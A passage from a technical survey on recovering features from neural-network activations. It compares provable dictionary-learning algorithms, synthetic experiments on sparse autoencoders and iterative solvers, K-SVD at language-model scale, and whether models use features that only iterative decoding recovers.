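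The proof requires m to be of order d and k to be below the order of 1/(μ log d). Under these assumptions, descent from a good starting point provably finds the global answer, even though it is a local search on a non-convex problem. This guarantee covers much the same kind of data as the one for the clustering method, so the theory is no reason to prefer formulas over descent.

### Beyond the square root of d

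For well-spread directions, all these limits are roughly √d or less. Compressed sensing with a known dictionary can handle nearly d active features, up to logarithmic factors, which raises the question of whether dictionary learning can too. The overlap test does not help here, because two activations share k²/m features on average. With k = 400 active features out of m = 16,384, that is almost ten, so nearly every pair overlaps.

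Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014), in *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, compare coordinates instead of activations. In the simplest version, the dictionary has no negative entries and each feature is independently on or off. An active feature then raises all the coordinates in which its direction is large. Other features obscure the rise in any one coordinate, but the sum over a small "signature set" of coordinates can reveal it. The algorithm searches all small sets of coordinates for those whose coordinates rise together, and uses these sets to estimate whole directions.

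The method works for k up to d divided by a power of log d, but the number of sets makes the running time quasipolynomial, with an exponent of order log² d. Ignoring constants, that is about 10²⁵⁰ steps for d = 4,096. The method also requires each feature to have large entries in some coordinates and to share few of those coordinates with any other feature. Rotating the activation space preserves every inner product between features but can destroy this property, so this requirement is much more specific than low coherence.

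Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014) used the sum-of-squares method, which approximates a polynomial problem by increasingly large convex programs. As Arora and colleagues describe the result, it allows k up to d^(1−γ) for any positive γ, but reaching an error of ε takes time d raised to a power of 1/ε. A useful estimate generally needs an ε of about 1/k, which makes the running time exponential. A later version runs in polynomial time if the target error stays constant.

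### SPORADIC

Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, present SPORADIC, a spectral algorithm that recovers features in polynomial time even when the number of features active in each activation grows nearly linearly with the dimension. It first finds the subspace spanned by each activation's active features, then intersects these subspaces to isolate individual features. It needs no starting guess, convex program or gradient.

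To find the subspace for a reference activation y₀, the algorithm computes a weighted covariance matrix, the average over all activations y of

(y₀ · y)² yyᵀ

Suppose again that all active values are 1 or −1. An activation that contains a given feature i has an average weight of roughly

(aᵢ · y₀)² + k²/d

The first term is about 1 if feature i is active in y₀ and about k/d otherwise. The second comes from the other features in y. With 32 active features in 4,096 dimensions, activations that contain a given feature have an average weight of about 1.25 if that feature is active in y₀ and 0.26 if it isn't. With 400 active features, the averages are about 40.1 and 39.2. The method works beyond the limit of the overlap test because averaging over enough activations can detect a difference too small to detect from a single inner product.

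Most of the weighted covariance now comes from the k²/d term, which is unrelated to y₀. If all features are equally common, this part is a multiple of the ordinary covariance, which one can estimate separately. SPORADIC subtracts the best-fitting multiple. The remainder is approximately proportional to the sum of aᵢaᵢᵀ over the features active in y₀, plus a term that lies almost along y₀. Its k leading eigenvectors therefore span nearly the same subspace as the active features.

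This holds exactly for the dictionary of 16 coordinate vectors and 16 Hadamard columns, which can't be recovered from the ordinary covariance. Suppose every pair of features is equally likely to be active, with values of 1 or −1, and let y₀ = e₁ + h₁. The weighted covariance then has one eigenvalue of 0.173, one of 0.091 and fourteen of 0.027. The eigenvectors for the two largest point along e₁ + h₁ and e₁ − h₁, so they span the plane of e₁ and h₁. Neither eigenvector is a feature, because e₁ and h₁ aren't perpendicular.

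A second reference activation, e₁ + h₂, gives the plane spanned by e₁ and h₂. The two planes meet only along e₁, which isolates that feature. With 16,384 features and 32 active at a time, two activations share 0.06 features on average, so pairs that share any feature usually share only one. With 400 active, isolating a feature takes sets of three activations, which share about 0.24 features on average.

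Estimated subspaces rarely intersect exactly, so the algorithm looks for directions that nearly lie in both. If F₁ and F₂ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of

(I − F₂F₂ᵀ)F₁

are the sines of the angles between them. A value near zero marks a shared direction. SPORADIC accepts a feature only if exactly one singular value is below a threshold such as 1/2.

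The resulting directions are rough but accurate enough to refine. The algorithm treats a feature as active in an activation if the feature's estimated direction lies mostly within the subspace for that activation. This test provably recovers the full set of active features for every activation. The algorithm then averages yyᵀ over all activations y in which feature i is active, again subtracts a multiple of the ordinary covariance, and takes the leading eigenvector as a new estimate of the feature's direction. This estimate is accurate enough to determine the signs of the feature's values. Averaging the sign-corrected activations gives a final estimate whose error goes to zero as the amount of data increases.

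SPORADIC uses a fixed number of algebraic or spectral steps, each of which is an inner product, a comparison, an average, or an eigenvector or singular-vector computation. The weighted covariance equals the fourth-order moment tensor multiplied by y₀ along two of its axes, much as Jennrich's algorithm multiplies a tensor by a random vector. SPORADIC works with d by d matrices, so it never has to store the tensor.

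The proof assumes that:

- AAᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and no two directions overlap by more than the order of log d/√d;
- A has the restricted isometry property at order 2k, with a small constant;
- every set of k features is equally likely to be active;
- active values are independent, symmetric about zero, and within a constant factor of one another in size.

Random directions satisfy the conditions on A with high probability if d is large enough. The main result then allows k to be d/(log d)^(6+2η) for some positive η, with slightly more than d log² d features. This bound on k is nearly linear in d only asymptotically. Even with η set to zero and all constants set to one, d/(ln d)⁶ is below 1 until d reaches about 24 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a layer of 4,096 dimensions.

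The algorithm does better in practice than this suggests. Novikov and White ran it with 600 features in 300 dimensions, using 10,000 to 22,000 activations, and the error fell as the number of activations increased. They processed only the first 500 subspaces and measured errors only for the features they had correctly recovered, so the experiment didn't test whether the algorithm can recover a whole dictionary. In other simulations, the number of active features the algorithm could handle grew in proportion to d when the number of activations grew as d⁴, and more slowly with less data.

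That amount of data is a serious obstacle. For d = 768, d⁴ is about 3.5 × 10¹¹ activations. The stated running time for N activations is of order N²d², which comes to about 7 × 10²⁸ operations, or more than 2,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. When k is only about √d, the number of activations needed falls to order d, up to logarithmic factors.

### How the algorithms compare

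The table leaves out constants, and N is the number of activations. The running time for the linear programs comes from the comparison in *On Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries from Incomplete Samples* (Nguyen, Soni and Hegde, 2018).

| Algorithm | Range of m | Active features allowed | Running time | Class of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | m = d | √d | at least d⁴ | convex solver with a global answer |
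| Overlapping groups | m > d | 1/(μ log d), and at most m^(2/5) to nearly √m | N²d | fixed algebraic or spectral steps, then iterative refinement |
| Signature sets | not much larger than d | d/polylog(d) | d^(log² d) | exhaustive search over small sets |
| Spectral start and descent | order d | 1/(μ log d) | md²N for the start, mdN per update | spectral steps, then descent with a proof |
| Sum of squares | m > d | d^(1−γ) | polynomial only for constant error | convex solver |
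| SPORADIC | slightly above d log² d in the main result | d/(log d)^(6+2η) | N²d², with N up to d⁴ | fixed algebraic or spectral steps |

### Whether language-model features fit the assumptions

Nguyen and colleagues describe random, nearly uniform codes and incoherent dictionaries as standard assumptions in this field. A language model's features probably violate most of these assumptions.

The assumption about signs matters least. Feature values are often non-negative, but subtracting one activation from another makes their distribution symmetric, though this also doubles the number of active features. Unequal strengths are harder to handle. A feature with strength 10 in both y₀ and y contributes 100 to their inner product and 10,000 to the weight in SPORADIC. Codes in the language model Qwen3-4B contain a few very large values, which could dominate the weighted covariance.

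The clustering method may merge features with similar directions. If "Christmas" and "December" overlap by more than 1/2, an activation that contains only one can pass the overlap test with an activation that contains only the other. Any pair that overlaps by more than about 0.23 violates SPORADIC's restricted isometry condition. SPORADIC's assumption about AAᵀ is easier to check, because under the model it means that activations vary by nearly the same amount in every direction. Rescaling the data can make this true, but it also changes the overlaps between features.

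Many features of language are very rare, while others, such as the text being in English, may be active on most inputs. In the clustering method, three activations count as sharing a feature if they have at least Nk/(10m) common neighbours. A feature less than a tenth as common as the average produces fewer than that, so the method misses it. Lowering the threshold would produce more false groups. A feature active on half of all inputs would be shared by a quarter of all pairs. By comparison, 6% of pairs share any feature when 32 out of 16,384 are active uniformly at random.

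SPORADIC has a related problem when some features are much more common than others. An active feature adds variance to the weighted covariance in proportion to its frequency, while an absent one adds about k/d times its own frequency. With 32 active features in 4,096 dimensions, k/d is 1/128, so an absent feature more than 128 times as common as an active one will tend to stand out more.

Features that occur together cause the most fundamental difficulty. Suppose again that "dog" is never active without "animal". Any two activations with "dog" also share "animal", so the clustering method puts them in the "animal" group and never forms one for "dog". SPORADIC would miss "dog" even if it were given every subspace exactly, because any intersection that contains "dog" also contains "animal" and is at least two-dimensional. The fourth-order tensor method instead returned the sum of the two directions.

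This comes partly from the data. If the two strengths vary independently and can have either sign, activations about dogs fill the plane spanned by both directions. Almost any other direction in that plane could then replace "dog" without making the codes less sparse. The same ambiguity would arise with a sparse autoencoder.

Novikov and White leave less uniform supports to future work. Arora and colleagues' paper on overlapping groups includes a second theorem that allows sets of three features to be active together up to almost d^(1/4) times as often as they would be if independent. For d = 4,096, d^(1/4) is only 8. By comparison, if an "animal" feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 inputs and a "dog" feature is active only when "animal" is, the two are active together 1,000 times as often as they would be if independent. The theorem also requires k to be at most on the order of d^(1/4),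 even when the directions are well spread.

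## Experiments on whether the encoder or the dictionary fails

A sparse autoencoder learns an encoder and a dictionary together, without the guarantees that some dictionary-learning algorithms have. When its codes are wrong, the encoder may have failed despite a good dictionary, or the dictionary's directions may not match those of the features. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so to tell these failures apart, researchers generate artificial activations from a dictionary and codes that they choose.

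Researchers usually score the results of these experiments with the mean correlation coefficient. To compute it, they pair each learned feature with a different true feature so that the pairs match as well as possible, then average the absolute correlations between the paired features' values across inputs. A score of 1 means the learned values are correct apart from the order, sign and scale of the features. The same kind of pairing works for comparing learned directions with true ones.

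### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues started with a small problem: 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active on each input. They compared four methods:

- a sparse autoencoder with the usual one-layer encoder;
- an autoencoder with a deeper encoder, which has a hidden layer;
- inference-time optimisation, which keeps a trained autoencoder's dictionary but solves the L1-penalised problem for each input instead of using the encoder;
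- sparse coding, which solves that problem for each input while it is also learning the dictionary.

An encoder can lose accuracy even without errors in the dictionary. With the true dictionary, deeper encoders scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder, and inference-time optimisation scored highest. When the researchers trained the one-layer encoder directly on the true codes, it still scored about 0.1 lower than the widest of the deeper encoders. This gap was slightly larger in a problem with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

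The results changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary from 1,024 activations. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than every other method on the codes, and about 10% higher than the sparse autoencoder on the dictionary. Inference-time optimisation did no better than the encoder it replaced, which suggests that the autoencoder's dictionary had become the main limitation. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they used a basic solver for this method and may have underestimated it.

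Sparse coding beat the sparse autoencoder at nearly every combination of sizes tested, though its lead was smaller when some features were much more common than others. Part of the lead may come from how the two methods handle negative feature values. The paper describes the feature values as draws from a standard normal distribution, so about half are negative. The L1-penalised problem that sparse coding solves allows negative values, but an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot output them.

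### Combinations absent from training

These tests used the same kinds of inputs for training and evaluation, so an encoder might do well on them by relying on which features usually occur together. The three colours show how this can go wrong. Suppose the training data mix red with green and green with blue, but never red with blue, and a linear classifier has to detect whether red is above half strength. The inner product of an activation with (1, 1/√3) equals the strength of red minus the strength of blue, whatever the amount of green. A classifier that checks whether this number is above one half makes no mistakes on the training mixtures, because blue is absent whenever red is present.

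On a mixture of red and blue, the detector finds red only if red exceeds blue by more than one half. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the mixtures in which red is stronger than one half, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%. The activation still determines the code, and the subtraction rule for the three colours recovers that code exactly.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this kind of test with 50 to 10,000 features, 10 of them active at a time. In the training data, whenever one chosen feature was active, the other nine active features came from the first half of the list, while in the test data they came from the second half. A classifier then predicted from the codes whether the chosen feature's value was above 0.5.

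FISTA, the accelerated version of ISTA, did well at every size when it had the true dictionary. Its codes had a correlation score of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, and the classifier was about 97% accurate on the new ones. FISTA computes the code for each activation from scratch, so it doesn't matter which combinations occurred in training.

The researchers also tested DL-FISTA, which learns a dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates. With up to 500 features, classifiers using its codes reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. With 10,000 features, its correlation score dropped to about 0.3, though the score was similar for familiar and new combinations. Sparse autoencoder codes gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

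In a version with three features in two dimensions, adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder made recovery nearly perfect on combinations of features seen in training. On the held-out combination, however, the encoder returned codes that used only the training combinations. The gains that O'Neill and colleagues found with deeper encoders may therefore not extend to unfamiliar combinations.

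### Replacing only the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested which part of a sparse autoencoder was failing by keeping its trained dictionary and replacing the encoder with FISTA. For most types of autoencoder, the scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, much as with the original encoder. If the encoder had been the only problem, the replacement should have brought the codes close to those from the true dictionary. DL-FISTA, with its own dictionary, scored about 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked.

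With 5,000 features, changing the sparsity penalty raised FISTA's score slightly, to about 0.4 on some autoencoder dictionaries, compared with 0.25 for the encoder. With the true dictionary, FISTA scored about 0.95. The learned directions had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way, so the researchers concluded that the dictionary was what limited performance.

This conclusion may depend on how the researchers trained the autoencoders. Two of the types used a ReLU or a JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero. In the tests with 100 features, 10 of them active, these encoders activated about 90 features, and only about one in ten of those was correct, no better than chance. The sparsity penalty in training was also one-thousandth of the one used for FISTA, and a larger penalty might have produced better dictionaries.

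Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k largest values, fit this explanation. With 100 features, the average cosine between their directions and the true ones was 0.93. Using the Top-K dictionary, FISTA scored about 0.87 on new combinations, but only about half the features the Top-K encoder selected were correct. The encoder seems to have been the weaker part here. It is unclear whether the same holds for more features, because the paper's text gives cosines of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 at 5,000 features, while one caption gives values above 0.9 for Top-K at every size.

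The Top-K dictionary was also a useful starting point for DL-FISTA, which raised its score from 0.87 to 0.94 in about five rounds of updates. Starting from a random dictionary, DL-FISTA took about 50 rounds to reach the same score.

A shortage of data could explain why DL-FISTA failed with many features. The researchers used 5,000 training activations however many features there were. With 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appears in only about five activations. There are also more features than activations, so a dictionary could include every activation as a feature and explain each one with a single active feature. Sparsity then gives no reason to prefer the true dictionary.

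The experiments varied the amount of data only for 100 features in 47 dimensions. DL-FISTA scored about 0.5 with 100 activations, when each feature appeared about ten times, and 0.98 with 1,000 activations, when each appeared about 100 times. For each of 10,000 features to appear that often would take 100,000 activations. The experiments therefore don't show whether DL-FISTA fails because there are many features or because it has too few examples of each.

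Even with 100,000 activations, the autoencoders with ReLU and Top-K encoders levelled off at scores of about 0.35 to 0.45, and the one with a JumpReLU encoder fell below 0.1.

### Tests on language models

Real activations have no true codes to compare against, so researchers use indirect measures. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a classifier on each method's codes and measured its accuracy on new text, using eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. The table gives the average accuracies from the latest version of the paper, which corrects the presentation of the Gemma results.

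| Model | Features | DL-FISTA | Sparse autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

The Pythia difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, but the Gemma result is clearer. On Gemma, DL-FISTA outperformed a Top-K autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and raw activations on six. But DL-FISTA changed both the dictionary and the way of finding codes, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The datasets also don't hold out known combinations of concepts, so they can't reveal the failure that the artificial data were designed to test.

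O'Neill and colleagues instead measured how easy the features were to explain. They trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 features in 768 dimensions. For 500 features per method, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of what activated each feature. A second instance of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of actual activations that were predicted.

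The median interpretability score was 0.83 for a deeper encoder and around 0.6 for both the ordinary sparse autoencoder and an iterative form of sparse coding, so solving for each input separately did not improve interpretability. But O'Neill and colleagues had not optimised their iterative method for this scale, and it had the largest reconstruction error of the three. It also had about 19 active features per token after they removed negligible values, compared with 31 for the deeper encoder and 36 for the ordinary one.

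They have no explanation for the deeper encoder's advantage. Its features may be closer to those of GPT-2, or they may simply be easier to describe from the strongest examples, which were the ones GPT-4o saw.

### Encoders that iterate during training

Replacing an encoder after training leaves the dictionary unchanged, but training with a better solver from the start might also improve the dictionary. In 2025, Costa and colleagues introduced an autoencoder that uses matching pursuit as its encoder. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, gradient descent adjusts its dictionary through all of the matching-pursuit steps.

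Matching pursuit subtracts each feature's contribution before looking for the next, so the part of the activation that two similar features share isn't counted twice. It also tends to select broad features before more specific ones, which can reveal a hierarchy. But it never revises earlier values, so interference between similar features stays in the code. FISTA avoids this error by updating all the values together, although its penalty still shrinks them.

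Vompa's comparison of matching pursuit with iterative hard thresholding also used encoders that iterate during training. He trained them on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, using short stories, and on a layer of CLIP, using photographs of pets. The thresholding encoders start from a one-pass code and refine it. The table lists the share of the variance in the activations that each autoencoder reproduced, as well as the increases in the model's loss, all averaged over three training runs.

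| Encoder | CLIP variance | CLIP loss increase | Qwen3-4B variance | Qwen3-4B loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, Top-K | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| Thresholding, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| Thresholding, 8 steps | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| Thresholding, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

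On CLIP, four thresholding steps roughly halved the loss increase. On Qwen3-4B, they made almost no difference and further steps made the loss increase larger, while matching pursuit reduced it by more than half. Extra computation does not explain the difference between the two methods, because 16 thresholding steps use about as much computation as 32 matching-pursuit steps. The choice of iterative method can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

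On Qwen3-4B, all the encoders reproduce almost the same share of the variance, even though their loss increases differ by a factor of three. A few very large values probably account for most of the variance, so an autoencoder can reproduce nearly all of it and still miss smaller features that the model depends on.

Running each encoder with the dictionaries trained for the others would help show whether the better results come from better directions, better codes or both.

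### K-SVD at the scale of a language model

K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, learns a dictionary without gradient descent. It alternates between two steps:

1. Encode every activation with the current dictionary, for example by matching pursuit.
2. Update the features in turn. For each one, take the activations that use it and subtract the contributions of all their other features. The leading singular vectors and singular value of what remains give the feature's new direction and values.

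By the Eckart–Young theorem, the second step finds the globally best direction and values for that feature, provided that the other features and the set of activations that use it stay fixed. Each update is therefore an explicit spectral computation. The alternation as a whole is still a non-convex local search, because the encoding step may choose the wrong features and a better dictionary may require changing many directions at once. In this respect K-SVD is like training a sparse autoencoder, even though it needs no learning rate.

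Older implementations were too slow for language models. According to *DB-KSVD*, a straightforward version would need over 30 days to learn 4,096 features from 2.6 million Gemma-2-2B activations with 20 active features each. The paper's version takes about eight minutes. It computes the inner products between all directions in advance, so adding a feature to a code requires only finding the largest reading and adding a vector. It also updates many features in parallel and processes the activations in batches.

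The 30-day figure is an extrapolation from a smaller problem. The speed-up also depends on the settings. Based on the paper's timings, it is about 12,000-fold in this case but only about 470-fold with 80 active features.

On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 features, DB-KSVD did better than a standard ReLU autoencoder on nearly all the SAEBench measures. These include how much of the language model's performance remains after reconstruction, how well the features identify known concepts and whether the dictionary separates concepts that often occur together. DB-KSVD performed about as well as newer autoencoders, except that its features were harder for a language model to explain. The results were similar for Pythia-160M and for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

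The paper also compares the methods on DINOv2-B, a vision model. With 32 active features, DB-KSVD reproduced 81.7% of the variance, compared with 79.4% for a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder scored higher on identifying image classes from single features, at 0.932 against 0.893.

### Whether both methods are near a limit

*DB-KSVD* suggests that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limits for problems of this size. However, in the artificial data with 5,000 features, DL-FISTA and the sparse autoencoders also had similar scores, and most of their directions were wrong, while FISTA with the true dictionary recovered nearly everything. DL-FISTA and the autoencoders had only 5,000 activations to learn from, so they may still have been close to what that amount of data allowed. With 100 features and enough data, DL-FISTA scored 0.98 and no autoencoder's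 own encoder came near that score, so a sparse autoencoder can fall well short of what is possible.

Some of the paper's own results are also evidence against a limit. Many directions in DB-KSVD's dictionary almost coincided with another direction, especially when few features were active. These may be duplicates of a single feature, which would leave less room for others. A variant, Matryoshka DB-KSVD, fits a small group of features first, then fits larger groups to whatever remains. Its directions overlapped less, and its features were easier to explain and better at separating related concepts, so the original version cannot have been at the limit on those measures. The variant did slightly worse on two other measures, including how well it preserved the language model's performance.

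The amount of data may also matter. *DB-KSVD* cites a theoretical result that, under a Gaussian model, the number of activations needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of features. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the paper reverses this relationship, with the number of recoverable features growing as the square of the number of samples. Quadrupling the data would support at most twice as many features under the paper's rule, but sixteen times as many under the post's.

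The post makes the same mistake about active features. It states that the number that can be recovered grows with the square of the dimension, but the paper derives a guarantee that grows with the square root. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the square root is 48. The square is over five million, far more than the roughly 1,152 active features beyond which uniqueness generally fails.

If the unknown constant in the rule for data and the signal-to-noise ratio are both set to one, 4,096 features would need about 17 million activations and 16,384 would need about 268 million. DB-KSVD used 2.6 million. These estimates are rough, and the researchers found that more data did not further improve their preliminary measures. But such measures can be good even when the recovered features are wrong. In the artificial data with 10,000 features, a linear classifier still detected its one target feature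 well on new combinations, while linear estimates of all the features had a correlation score below 0.1.

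## Whether features that need iterative recovery are used by the model

An iterative solver may recover a feature that a language model stores in its activations but never uses. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose sparse autoencoders over classic dictionary-learning methods partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features "which the model itself cannot access". If interpretability only needs the features that the next layer can read in one step, one-pass decoding is enough once the dictionary is known.

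### The "too strong" objection

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers use a bank of neurons to process each token separately.

1. Researchers want the features that affect what the model does next.
2. Each neuron in the next MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a simple nonlinearity.
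3. The model can therefore use only features that one such step can read.
4. Iterative solvers can recover features that no such step can read.
5. So some of the features that they recover may play no part in the model's behaviour.

Whether the first premise holds depends on why one wants the features. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a property of the text, which exists whether or not any model uses it. Someone who only wants to detect that property can read it from an activation the model ignores. But an explanation of the model's behaviour needs features that affect that behaviour, and Bricken and colleagues ask that a feature's downstream effects match its interpretation.

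Bricken and colleagues support the fourth premise by noting that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, and that the network "certainly isn't" solving it. This is weak support, because matching pursuit and FISTA don't solve the general problem either, and their steps take so little compute that a network might run them too. Bricken and colleagues add that a sparse autoencoder resembles an MLP layer and so should be about as powerful. The two have the same kind of architecture, but the autoencoder can be much larger. Their largest had 131,072 hidden units and read a layer of 512 neurons.

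The third premise is the most doubtful, although it fits the model they studied, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. They decomposed the MLP neuron activations. Essentially only linear maps lie between these activations and the output scores, so no later layer could refine an initial estimate of the features. Larger models have dozens of further layers that might do so.

### Reading a feature over several layers

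*Toy Models of Superposition* described linearly represented features as "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can select one in a single step. But the bounds of Garg and colleagues imply that a layer can represent features as directions and still have too few dimensions for any linear map to read them all accurately. Researchers could change such a feature by moving the activation along its direction, but the next layer might have no neuron that responds to it reliably. The worry about inaccessible features is therefore coherent, and evidence for linear representation does not show that one step is enough to recover a feature.

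The three colours show how a second layer can help. When at most two colours are present, red's true value is

y₁ + |y₂|/√3

near the line on which only red is active, so it bends where y₂ changes sign. On the opposite side of the origin, between green and blue, red is simply zero and nothing bends. A ReLU neuron's output bends along a whole straight line. A weighted sum of such neurons can't bend on one half of a line through the origin and stay straight on the other, so no single layer of ReLU neurons gives red exactly, however many neurons it has. (A wide layer can approximate it.)

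Two layers with one neuron each can compute red's value exactly. Let r, g and b be the entries of the minimum-norm code, which are linear in the activation. The first layer computes p = ReLU(r − g) and the second computes q = ReLU(r − p − b). Red's value is p + q. For the orange (1, 1/2, 0), the minimum-norm code is (1/2, 0, −1/2), so p and q are both 1/2 and red is 1, the correct value. The only other requirement is a spare coordinate to carry p to the second layer.

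O'Neill and colleagues call the one-step limit "overly restrictive" because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. But the objection is about how the model reads an activation, not how it produces one. Twenty layers could together write a feature that the next layer reads in one step. The reply works only if later layers also take several steps to decode what earlier ones wrote. The high interpretability scores of their deeper encoder don't show this, since a feature can be easy to describe without having any effect.

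### Transformers as sparse solvers

A transformer can run an iterative solver, at least by construction. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, consider prompts that list the rows of a matrix A together with the matching entries of y = Ax, where x is a sparse code that the model never sees. The task is to predict the entry for one more row. They choose weights so that each block of the transformer updates an estimate of x by

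x ← soft(x − cMAᵀ(Ax − y), θ)

where c is a scaling factor and M is a matrix stored in the block's weights. This is ISTA with an extra matrix M. The attention layer computes the correction and the MLP layer does the soft-thresholding with ReLUs. With suitable weights the error shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks, and the same weights work for different random matrices.

This is weaker support for iterative decoding in language models than it looks. The guarantee requires on the order of k² log m rows, where the number of rows corresponds to the dimension of a layer. With that order of rows, a fixed linear decoder can already recover approximate values for every input. Where the theorem applies, iteration therefore makes the values more accurate but doesn't recover features that a linear map would miss.

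The construction also keeps the whole estimate of x in the model's hidden state, which has 2m + 2 coordinates for m features. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features is too small to hold that. The model would have to store the estimate in superposition too, or work on a few features at a time.

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on this task, with 20 features, 3 of them active, and 10 rows. If its unknown constant were one, the theorem would require more than 3,000 rows. A 12-layer transformer with the structure of the construction predicted the missing entry better than ISTA and FISTA, and a 12-layer GPT-2-style model did better still. Both transformers improved a lot when every code in training and testing used only the first 10 features, so they had learned something about which codes to expect. But these tests measure prediction error, and a model could predict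 well using some other algorithm. Both models also had more dimensions than there were features.

Vompa cites the construction to argue that language models have the capacity for nonlinear decoding and could hold features too densely packed for ordinary sparse autoencoders to recover. He adds that how much the models use this capacity is unknown.

### Computing on features in superposition

A model that uses features has to compute new ones from them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must compute the AND of every pair of on/off features. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

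Their design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of them are active. A neuron connected to features 1, 2 and 7 fires when 1 and 2 are active, but also when 1 and 7 are. To read the AND of 1 and 2, the design averages all the neurons connected to both. Few of those are also connected to 7, so having 1 and 7 active adds little to the average. For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the input features are themselves in superposition. These savings are asymptotic, and Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ m, the factor in the first bound, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features.

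When the inputs are in superposition, the neurons read them through a single linear map, the transpose of the dictionary. The design works only because that map already recovers every feature approximately. Hänni and colleagues also prove that the weaker condition of separability, where some flat boundary divides the activations with a feature from those without it, isn't enough in general. Two features may each be separable while no MLP layer can make their AND separable, because the margins are too thin. This favours the objection, because it gives a reason to expect that features the next layer has to combine will be easy to read in one step.

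*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on how many features a layer can compute. Storing n features can take as few as about log n dimensions, but computing n new ones takes at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons. This is because a network that can be set to output n given ANDs in any order must distinguish n! tasks, which takes about n log n bits of parameters. A single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix with one bit per weight could therefore compute at most about 900,000 outputs. A layer can represent far more features than that, so a model may well store features that it can't process individually.

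The limit applies to a network that must be adjustable to every task in the family. A single fixed task can require fewer resources, so the design above, which computes all the pairs at once, doesn't contradict the limit.

Interference would build up if each layer passed its errors to the next. Hänni and colleagues put a correction layer after each computing layer. For on/off features, the function

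2 ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(x − 3/4)

illustrates the principle. It sends every value below 1/4 to 0 and every value above 3/4 to 1, so readings of 0.1 and 0.9 become exact again. With such layers, they argue, a network of width d can imitate circuits of width about d^1.5 and any polynomial depth on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, the proof is a sketch with draft supporting material. Adler and Shavit also prevent errors from accumulating, by recovering the on/off values exactly and encoding them again.

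This kind of correction is a form of decoding over several layers, but it starts from readings that are already roughly right. It also relies on features having only two values, because rounding would destroy the information in a feature whose strength varies.

### What trained models do

Gradient descent may not find any of these designs. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a small network with 50 ReLU neurons that had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that the network beat a baseline that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then traced the advantage to a linear mixing of the features that the network's fixed embedding had added to the task, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

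Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss. The network still handled only half the features when trained on squared error, but it handled all 100 when trained on the fourth power of the error, using 5 to 7 neurons for each. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is causal evidence that a trained network computes in superposition, but the network is a one-layer toy whose loss requires every output. *Compressed Computation* (2025) similarly gives its toy model a trainable readout to stand in for later layers that need many of the ANDs, so in both cases the researchers built in the use of the features.

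A feature that can be read from a language model's activations isn't necessarily used by the model. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights represents the AND of every pair of sparse features in a form a linear map can read. To read one pair, the map adds the activations of the neurons in which the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts the others. A probe could therefore find "French and about cooking" in an untrained layer. One-pass methods, like iterative ones, can thus recover features the model doesn't use, and restricting the encoder doesn't remove this problem.

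### An experiment that would decide

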